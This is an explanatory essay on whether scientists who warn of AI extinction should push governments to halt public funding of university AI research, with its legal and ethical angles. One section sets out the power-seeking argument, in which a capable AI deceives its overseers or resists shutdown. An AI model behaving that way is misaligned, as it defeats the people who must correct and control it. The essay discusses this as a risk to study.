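# Should Governments Halt AI Research Funding Because Researchers Warn of Extinction?

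## The warnings and the proposal to stop funding university AI research

Since 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed public statements warning of extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. The signatories include some of the best-known researchers in the field, many of whom hold university posts. Governments pay for much of university research.

One response to the warnings is a proposal that researchers who believe AI endangers humanity should press governments to stop funding AI research at universities. The argument is that if progress in AI brings the danger closer, governments help bring it closer by funding some of that progress through research grants. Researchers cannot order a company to stop, but they advise ministries and sit on the panels that award grants, so they ought to have the most influence over public funding. A funding halt would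 leave the research legal, and universities could continue it with other money.

The proposal raises three separate questions: whether the risk is real, whether public funding adds to it, and whether a halt would reduce it. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may still reject the proposal because they believe that universities contribute little to the danger or that the work would move to other funders.

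Katja Grace came close to the proposal in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people worried about extinction had long dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, and she listed ways it might happen, including a general decline in AI funding and persuading researchers, funders and hardware makers to stop advancing the field. She did not single out governments or universities, and she had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, challenged researchers who think today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone to call for the elimination of those systems.

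### Why some researchers expect a loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a world in which machines make every important decision and nobody can take that power back.

Researchers think such an outcome could come about in more than one way. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios' September 2026 account of the dispute, separates the harm people could do with AI, for instance by designing biological weapons, from the harm that could follow if a system escaped human control. The second danger is less familiar. Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished system what goals it will pursue in a new situation. If the system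 plans well and pursues a goal over a long time, staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal, as would money, computing power and freedom from correction. A capable enough system might therefore deceive its overseers or resist shutdown even though nobody wanted it to, and if it were much better at planning than they were, they might fail to stop it.

Philosophers call this the argument from power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper that challenges recent versions of the argument, counts it as one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other is the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems able to improve AI would set off runaway growth in ability. The two are connected because a system that improved faster than people could follow would leave them little time to notice that its goals were wrong. The end point of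 that growth would be superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

Very little of what universities call AI research is an attempt to build such a thing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and companies now build almost all of them. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether through better training methods or larger models. Safety research aims to make them reliable, understandable and controllable. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, attributed the danger mainly to "scaling", the practice of building ever larger systems with more data and computing power. It described the vast majority of AI research with concrete applications, such as cancer detection, as unconcerned with scaling. A person could therefore accept all of the paper's claims about extinction and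 still see no reason to cut funding for research on reading X-rays.

### What the signatories asked for

Earlier warnings came with requests for more public money. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that universities, companies and government laboratories were pursuing AI energetically while research on avoiding harm had far less support, and it called public funding for that research the obvious next step. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that also called for research on avoiding AI's pitfalls.

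Some scientists did fear that warnings about AI would lose the field its grants. Yampolskiy (2021) reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about how it might affect future funding for AI research. The link between warnings and funding is therefore an old one, but these researchers drew it because they wanted to protect the funding.

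On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first of the recent warnings. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, under which outside experts would audit the design of advanced systems.

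The letter also states, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Its signatories wanted research redirected towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. They asked policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". A halt to all university AI funding would conflict with that last request because it would cut off safety research too. Many of the signatories were academics themselves, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley heading the list and professors filling most of its later pages.

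By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. According to CBS News, none of the major AI companies heeded it, and Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

The second warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The statement proposes no pause, law or budget. Its organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and see how many others shared it.

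The statement's brevity helped attract an unusual group of signatories. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 at release. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies then competing to build the systems in question. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of guardrails, new institutions and an effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, but the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement.

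The one-sentence statement leaves a lot open, including what the danger is. Several British academics said so in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath objected that the sentence did not indicate how eight billion people would die, and thought its writers owed the public an explanation. Oscar Mendez Maldonado of the University of Surrey read it as mostly about people using AI maliciously or neglectfully, and hardly about machines taking over. If specialists could not agree on what the signatories feared, it is hard to infer from the sentence that they wanted any particular policy.

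A year later, 25 leading AI scientists, including Hinton, were more concrete in a paper in *Science*. It set out urgent priorities for governments, including far more public money for the bodies that oversee AI, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than it had before. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments should not lift until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety covered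 it in its newsletter soon after the release, and the count later passed 71,000.

This prohibition has no end date, so it is more than a pause, but it is not meant to be permanent. Russell, who signed it, said in The Daily Beast that it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". The signatories did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to identify the projects it covers.

That gap is where the statement comes closest to research funding. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that he could not see how existing research could continue if developers first had to show that superintelligence was safe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and argued that the prohibition would cover only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, not ordinary AI. What the organisers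 wrote supports his reading. In the preamble they praise AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring, and in its announcement the Future of Life Institute directed its criticism at technology companies. Ball's objection still matters in practice, because somebody would have to decide which experiments come too close to producing superintelligence, and some of those might take place at universities.

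In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

The most prominent warnings came in September, beginning when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making an AI system's goals match what people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence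 under control.

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment methods. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening "in the very near term".

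The warnings came in posts and interviews with no common text, so there is no single demand to quote. In *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, Constantin (2026) describes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI urging a slowdown, the European Commission calling for global rules, and members of Congress proposing new rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. On 10 September, President Donald Trump was asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction and replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried that the United States might lose the race to China, over which he claimed a lead of about a year.

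None of these warnings included a request that governments stop funding AI research at universities. The demands concern companies and the most capable systems, and where the signatories mention public money, they want more of it. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, describes its goal in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* as an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, with narrow applications such as medical diagnosis left out. The proposal to halt university funding is therefore other people's inference from the warnings, though it might still be sound. Researchers who depend on grants have an obvious motive to overlook it, and Yampolskiy lists funding among the interests that make it hard for people in the field to judge its dangers fairly.

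### Who pays for AI research

In the United States, university AI research receives public money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds work of possible military use; and the Department of Energy, which funds high-performance computing. In the University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, professors Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann, who oppose cuts to these budgets, trace much of the hardware behind modern AI to such grants.

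Agencies have often funded important advances in AI without intending to. The Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* gives the example of Paul Werbos, who was studying the economics of complex systems at Harvard with DARPA money when he developed a method for neural networks to "teach themselves". He later ran an NSF programme that supported forerunners of today's deep learning. A funder trying to stop AI at that point would have struggled to tell which grant to refuse.

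Companies pay for frontier AI, and a halt to public grants would not reduce their budgets. Philanthropists have long funded much of the safety research. In 2014 the most important centre for it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relied mostly on donations. Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a worldwide research programme, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The same paper mentions a grant from the European Research Council, a public body, to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence. Governments have therefore funded research on the risk as well as the technology.

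American universities have also come under financial pressure for reasons unrelated to extinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had capped what it pays towards buildings and staff, and that 22 state attorneys general had sued and won a temporary block in their states. In 2026 the White House announced a plan to move around $200 billion of research funding. The money would go from universities to individual scientists and a national programme of AI for science, according to TechRadar's *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding*.

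## What a funding halt is and how a government would impose one

A funding halt is one of five measures that are easy to confuse. They differ in whom they bind, whether they allow the work to continue with private money, and what ends them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Privately paid work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding halt | The public agencies that award grants | May continue | A decision to pay again, or the expiry of the law behind the halt |
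| Condition on grants | Whoever accepts the money | Usually may continue | The end of the grant |
| Ordinary budget cut | The agency whose budget shrinks | May continue | A larger budget |
| Moratorium | Everyone who does the work, or everyone who agreed to stop | Stops | A date or condition set at the start |
| Ban | Everyone under the law | Stops | Repeal |

If a laboratory replaced its public grant with a donation or a company contract, only a binding moratorium or a ban would stop its work. The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a prohibition that falls between the two, since it has no fixed end date but could be lifted if certain conditions were met.

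A funding halt singles out a kind of research, unlike an ordinary budget cut, though the two look almost the same in a budget table. Under a halt, an agency must refuse to fund that research even if it has plenty of money, whereas an agency with a smaller budget chooses for itself what to drop. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* describes a 72% reduction in federal funding for mathematics, after which the American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in backstop grants. A cut like that can take money from the mathematics behind AI, along with everything else, without any official deciding that any of it is dangerous.

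### Polak's letter to the National Science Foundation

The mathematician Jason Polak made a request of this kind in *Letter to the NSF*. He asked the agency to hold mathematicians and computer scientists to ethical guidelines, as funders already do with medical researchers. The guidelines would include a clause that funded research "will not be used for AI", except to identify AI's dangers.

Polak argued that AI takes away jobs on a large scale, isolates people, and works like a drug that keeps them from noticing the damage technology has done to nature. He did not mention extinction, and his example shows that someone can want to end public funding of AI without accepting anything the signatories said about losing control of it. He also emailed people at the NSF and found the response "quite disappointing".

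He asked for a condition on grants. The NSF would keep funding mathematics and computer science, and recipients would make a promise in return, but they could not keep that promise as he worded it. Rules on medical research mostly govern what researchers do to people during a study, which the researchers control, whereas a mathematician who publishes a theorem has no control over who uses it. A workable clause would have to cover what grantees themselves do with the money.

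The NSF has a way of hearing such requests. In September 2024 it invited universities, companies, nonprofits and governments to comment on research ethics, and said their answers might shape its future policies and programmes (Social Science Space, 2024). Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) describes a process Stanford scholars already run, in which researchers reflect on a project's ethics as part of applying for a grant, and offers the agency lessons from it. Because this kind of review considers projects one at a time, a funder could use it to turn down a risky AI experiment without banning the field.

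### The instruments

In the United States, either Congress or the research agencies could impose a halt, because Congress decides how much money the agencies get and the agencies decide which projects to fund.

The strongest way to impose a halt is through a clause in a spending law, because it leaves the funding agency no choice. Congress would prohibit spending money from the act on a certain kind of research, as it has done since the 1990s for research that destroys human embryos. Spending laws generally cover one year, so the clause lapses unless Congress repeats it.

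Courts hold agencies to such clauses. Timmer (2026), in *Appeals court agrees that Congress blocked cuts to research costs*, reports that an appeals court agreed Congress had already blocked the cap on overhead payments at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That clause protected funding, but one that forbade funding would bind an agency equally.

Congress can also abolish a whole programme. In 2025, it repealed the provision creating a $27 billion fund for clean-energy projects and took back the money the government had not yet committed.

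An agency acting alone would find it easiest to pause new awards, as the US government did in 2014 for some gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The agency would stop inviting or approving proposals on the subject but let existing projects finish. Because many grants last several years, the funded research would take years to end.

An agency still has to give reasons for a pause. In March 2026 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that the administration's broad pause on grant funding in 2025 was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that is not properly justified. The court also found that the trial judge had no power to make the government pay the states the money it had withheld, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026), a law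 firm's note for grant recipients. In a separate case the same court backed an order to unfreeze money that Congress had approved for infrastructure, agriculture and climate projects, as Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds* reports. If Congress had set money aside for AI research, an agency that simply withheld it would be in a similar position.

Conditions on grants are more flexible. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to fund family-planning clinics on condition that none of the money goes to abortion services. It has been less willing to allow conditions that restrict what recipients say outside the funded programme. The NSF could therefore probably forbid grantees to spend its money on training general-purpose AI models. A rule against doing such work with anyone's money would be harder to defend in court, at least where the work counts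 as speech.

A government's most drastic option is to end grants that researchers already hold. A federal regulation lets an agency terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Agencies relied heavily on this clause in 2025, and much of the litigation since then has been about what it permits.

### What courts decided about the mass terminations

The administration ended thousands of research grants in 2025, many because they dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion. The NSF alone terminated about 1,600, worth more than $1 billion out of a budget of $9 billion. In March 2026 a judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed over those terminations and an alleged freeze on new awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). These cases are a good guide to how far a president could go in stopping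 AI grants without Congress, though they did not concern the risk of extinction.

The Supreme Court made grant terminations hard to reverse. A trial judge had found that the NIH acted arbitrarily when it ended thousands of medical research grants. In August 2025 the justices paused the part of his decision that restored the grants, but left in place his block on the guidance documents behind the cuts (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants*, 2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Court reasoned that a challenge to a termination is really a claim for money, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, where contract disputes with the government are heard.

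The choice of court matters to a laboratory because the claims court can award damages but cannot order the government to continue a grant, even while the case is undecided, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. Researchers might win compensation long after their staff had left, so an administration that broke the rules could still achieve much of what it wanted.

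Constitutional claims have gone better for researchers. In April 2025 the NSF and two other agencies sent form letters to the University of California ending grants that no longer matched the agencies' priorities, and six researchers sued on behalf of their colleagues. The trial judge ordered the agencies to restore grants both to researchers who had lost them because of DEI and to those who complained only that the letters gave no proper explanation. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the order for the DEI group because the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The other group had to go to the claims court.

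The judges accepted that a government may create or close a programme as it likes, but held that it may not single out grants within a programme because it dislikes the recipients' views. The evidence strongly suggested that the NSF had searched for grants containing words such as "equity" and "justice".

Estimates of the money at stake vary widely. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026) gives about $324 million, and LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives roughly $1 billion. The government put the figure in the tens of millions, counting only what it had yet to pay out. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). This left the ruling in place but did not settle the question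 for the rest of the country.

In July 2026, Judge Talwani (2026) in Boston narrowed the termination rule itself, declaring in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* that agencies may not end a grant because of priorities they adopted after awarding it. The plaintiffs were twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia, and they held at least 1,180 active grants worth more than $5.3 billion. Talwani reasoned that federal rules require agencies to announce their priorities before anyone applies, which would be pointless if agencies could change them the next day. She added that a president may still set new priorities for new grants.

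She also said the rule is meant to let an agency end a grant when new evidence shows that the project cannot achieve its original goals. Evidence of AI's dangers probably would not qualify, because a project to make language models more accurate might be dangerous and still be able to achieve that goal.

Casey and Thanawala (2026), in *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, report that a judge restored more than $2.6 billion in research funding to Harvard after ruling that the cuts were illegal retaliation for its refusal to change its governance and policies. The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026. An AI funding halt would face the same charge of retaliation if it began with a university the president was quarrelling with, but not if it applied to every university.

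Congress has much more freedom to end funding than the administration does. In August 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled 6 to 4 that the administration had probably acted unlawfully when it ended billions of dollars in grants from the clean-energy fund. The recipients succeeded partly because their money was already in accounts at Citibank, so the judges treated the case as interference with property rather than a contract dispute. Most university research grants pay costs as they arise, so a laboratory could seldom make the same argument. The four dissenters thought that Congress's repeal of the programme had weakened the recipients' case, and JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) notes that the repeal leaves open whether the government may end the grants in future.

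A president could stop most new AI grants with fairly little legal risk if the agencies gave reasons and Congress had not ordered them to spend the money on AI. Ending existing grants would be legally doubtful, but researchers would find it hard to reverse. A lasting halt would require action by Congress.

### The academic-freedom objection

Academic freedom includes scholars' freedom to decide which questions to study. On this view, officials who close a field because they fear its results take over a judgement that belongs to researchers, and once they have done this to AI they could do it to virology or climate science. Opponents of a halt can add that refusing to fund research often amounts to forbidding it. The NSF is the largest single source of federal money for mathematics on American campuses, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence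 with Mathematics* (2024). The California researchers told the court that they had no other funding readily available, and the trial judge expected layoffs, interrupted graduate programmes and perhaps the loss of whole projects.

The usual reply is that nobody is entitled to a grant. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, made this argument most fully in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the California case. They said that a government suppresses nothing when it funds one activity and declines to fund another. They pointed out that agencies already reject most applications: the National Endowment for the Humanities funds about 900 of the 5,700 it receives each year, and the NSF, by the researchers' own figures, about 10,000 of 50,000. Everyone who is turned down remains free to do the work. In the Harvard appeal, another government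 lawyer said that "there's no First Amendment right to money", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this reply. It agreed that a government may choose what to fund, but repeated an older warning that even with subsidies, a government may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas". A halt on funding the training of large AI models would probably survive a challenge of this kind, because it would target an activity rather than opinions, and researchers would lose the same funding whatever their views.

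Polak's exception would be harder to defend. If an agency funded studies that identify AI's dangers but not studies that might find those dangers exaggerated, it would be favoring one answer to the question of how dangerous AI is. A safer rule would be to fund research on whether AI is dangerous, whatever the result.

I think the reply succeeds against the claim that a funding halt censors researchers, and it is especially strong in AI because companies pay for so much of the work. But it also weakens the case for a halt. The more easily researchers can find other money, the less a halt restricts their freedom and the less it reduces dangerous research.

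### What counts as AI research

A government would have to define which research the halt covers, whichever instrument it chose. A keyword search like the one the NSF used in 2025 would find thousands of projects that only use AI and would miss some of the mathematics that makes AI work.

The opposite policy has already raised this problem. The budget bill that House Republicans passed in May 2025 protected AI research while cutting much of the NSF's other science. Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, objected that AI depends on work that isn't labeled AI, including data management, distributed computing and programming languages. If they are right, a government that cut only what it called AI research would still fund much of the work AI depends on.

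Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Most people would call a doctoral grant in this field safety research, because the work may help developers notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal, but it may also help them build a better system. The NSF's grant programme *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* aims to find new ways to design AI and to make the resulting models explainable and interpretable. An official who closed the programme would end both kinds of work. To keep only the interpretability grants, the official would have to judge each application by its likely use.

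Biologists use neural networks to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which helps them understand diseases and design drugs. Whether this work counts as AI research or biology depends on whether a government classifies projects by their method or their purpose. A government trying to prevent a loss of control over AI has little reason to stop funding it, since a system that predicts protein shapes does not make plans or pursue goals in the world. Someone worried about biological weapons might want the halt to include it.

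Statistical learning theory is further from any product. Its researchers prove theorems about questions such as how many examples a program needs before it can make reliable predictions about new cases. Such a theorem could help engineers train a powerful model or show them when not to trust one, and the person who proves it may not know which. Other mathematicians work with AI more directly. Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, describes a week in October 2025 that mathematicians spent formalizing partial differential equations in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Collections of Lean proofs are also useful for training AI to do mathematics, so Polak's clause could cover this workshop, even though the equations date from the eighteenth century.

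A public computing cluster serves many research projects at once. One example from Duffy and Elbaum is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which gives thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to powerful computers for about $10 million a year in public money. Some use them to study how to keep training large AI models, and others work on materials or agriculture. Cutting the whole budget would affect all of them. The operator could instead refuse only very large training runs. This is probably the easiest limit to enforce in any of these cases because the machines record how much each person uses. Refusing those runs might also change very little. By the estimates Duffy and Elbaum cite, Google spent $191 million on training a single model, nineteen times the cluster's annual cost.

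A funding halt would not affect the salary of a professor paid by an AI company, or any experiment the company funded. It could still affect the professor's doctoral students if they live on federal grants, and the university might have to show that no public money had paid for the laboratory's computers. A government could require separate accounts for publicly and privately funded work. It would need a moratorium or a ban to stop the professor's research altogether.

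## Whether signing a warning commits a researcher to a funding halt

Even if a government can impose a halt, signatories may have no duty to ask for one. The case that they do is an argument about consistency, and it needs four premises:

1. The signatory believes that AI research raises the risk of human extinction.
2. Public money supports that research.
3. Stopping the money would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.
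4. Anyone who thinks a measure would lower the risk of extinction at an acceptable cost should press for it.

If all four hold, a signatory should press governments to stop funding AI research, and one who does not is either confused or not serious about the warning.

An argument that signing a warning commits a researcher to a funding halt can rely only on beliefs the researcher holds. A signatory who doubts that a halt would lower the risk may be wrong about policy but has not contradicted the warning. A signature is at most evidence that the signatory thinks AI research is dangerous, so critics have to show separately that the signatory also thinks a halt would help.

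### How critics have made the charge

Published versions of the charge mostly concern companies. The closest to a charge against researchers appeared on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. If so, they wrote, the company heads who signed should close their data centres at once and put governments in charge, while researchers should stop trying to make today's systems safe and "call for their elimination".

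The three did not think the condition held, because they thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They concluded that the harms AI was already causing deserved priority. Their description of signatories fits some people less well now. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the condition, since he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

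A signatory who thinks the danger depends on an unforeseen scientific advance may feel less urgency than one who thinks it comes from making present systems larger, but may have more reason to worry about grants. The companies that can afford to build larger systems matter most if size is the danger, whereas a university laboratory is a plausible place for an unforeseen advance. But nobody could say which grants to stop without knowing what the advance will be.

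In *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong*, a Marginal Revolution post that excerpts his Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined someone asking the signatories, "If you're so concerned, why don't you just stop working on AI?" Cowen, who does not think AI's current path poses an extinction risk, granted that they had a "perfectly legitimate response": if they left, someone less responsible might take charge. But he doubted that this would persuade the public. He also faulted them for making no recommendations, since scientists who saw a large asteroid coming would probably have specific ideas about how to deflect it.

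Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Stop Me Before I Kill Again* (2023) compares the signatories unfavourably with the biologists who, from 1975, wrote guidelines for their own experiments and applied them.

Critics made the charge again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* sums it up. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, made a similar complaint about the people behind "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Thompson observed that most of them then went back to work and built more powerful AI.

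In Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), student columnist Amelia Zai noted that the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement and kept building AI. UCLA has a $125 million semiconductor hub with partners including Meta and Broadcom, and she asked researchers who work with AI companies to weigh the consequences. Her concern was these partnerships, which a halt to public grants would leave in place.

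### What the signatories believed

Some people who signed a warning do not expect extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The signatories wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention, and their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

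The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot show what the tens of thousands of other signatories think. But it suggests that signing a long letter is weak evidence that the signatory believes any particular sentence in it. The organisers acknowledged this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which says that Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts, and that everyone else learned of it only when asked to sign.

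People who signed the one-sentence extinction statement can less easily say they meant something else, but they committed themselves only to making the risk a priority. Mowshowitz signed that statement and the 2025 one on superintelligence, but not the pause letter. He complains that people have used the pause letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if everyone who gives such warnings must have wanted a pause. Critics make a similar mistake when they assume that someone who warns about some AI research wants to end all of it.

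Many signatories fear only frontier systems. The Future of Life Institute explained that its letter addressed "a very small pool of actors" able to train models larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general. Yoshua Bengio, who helped with the letter, wrote soon afterwards in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He was worried about systems more powerful than GPT-4, "not AI at large". He accepted that safety required some slowing of technological progress, but called it "essential to invest public funds" in AI for purposes that companies often neglect, such as health research and climate change. He thought people were far less likely to misuse AI of that kind.

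At the time, Bengio was mostly describing harm that people might do with AI. He signed the extinction statement later that spring and still did not oppose public funding. VentureBeat reported that in a paper that autumn, he, Hinton and others asked companies and governments to spend one-third of their AI research budgets on safety. A government could do that only if it kept funding AI research.

James Koppel, one of the most worried people in Struckman and Kupiec's survey, argued that humanity should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of killing everyone. He thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. That limit would stop universities from building such systems with public money and companies from building them with their own, but it would still allow grants for research on less powerful systems. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted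 strong regulation of industry but said "it should not inhibit research".

A supporter of a halt can reply that university research and frontier AI are not so clearly separate. Phillip Isola of MIT told the students he would be more comfortable if AI development took place only in a research setting, but admitted that the two are hard to separate. Alan Winfield, another signatory, complained that companies were making vast amounts of money from publicly funded science. If he is right, someone who fears only frontier systems still has a reason to ask where the ideas behind them come from. How much public grants contribute to frontier systems is a factual question on which signatories can disagree without contradicting themselves.

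People who signed the 2025 statement made a firmer commitment. Someone who wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence could hardly support a public grant to develop it. Stuart Russell described the demand as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder. On his reading, a signatory could support such a grant once those measures existed. On either reading, the commitment would not affect most university grants.

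### Why they keep working

The usual answer to Cowen's question is that one person stopping changes little, but a halt that applied to everyone might change a great deal. Suppose ten laboratories are racing to build the same system. If one withdraws, it gives up its influence and the other nine still build the system at about the same time. If all ten have to stop, none falls behind.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said at a 2023 press conference that "No company has the power to stop this alone," as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio, major tech leaders call for six-month pause*. He argued that, for this reason, a company would want all companies to pause at once. A year after the pause letter, Future of Life Institute (2024) concluded that developers of the most advanced systems cared most about speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers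 would have to impose safety on them.

Common Dreams reported a less flattering explanation from Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee. He said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction but continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. Of these two reasons, only the race might justify continuing, and it is a weak justification because every competitor can use it. If each laboratory thinks the others are less responsible, each one's work gives the rest a reason to continue.

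This answer addresses Cowen's question much better than it addresses a funding halt. Supporters of a halt want professors to press for a rule that would apply to everyone who receives public money, rather than give up their own grants alone. Many signatories say they want a rule for everyone. A signatory who opposes the halt therefore has to argue that this is the wrong rule, because it would bind university laboratories, which are not in the race, and leave companies and other countries free to continue.

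University researchers also have less reason to argue that someone worse would replace them if they left. An Anthropic employee may influence how carefully the company trains its next model, but a professor with a federal grant to make training faster usually has no say in what companies do with the results.

### Hinton's defence of public research funding

Geoffrey Hinton is a good test of the consistency argument because he takes the risk of extinction seriously and also defends public funding for research. He discussed both in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post. Hinton said the United States was ahead of China in AI but would lose its lead. He said that anyone who wanted a country to be behind in twenty years should "mess with the funding of basic science" and attack its research universities. He called this "a complete disaster" in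 the long run.

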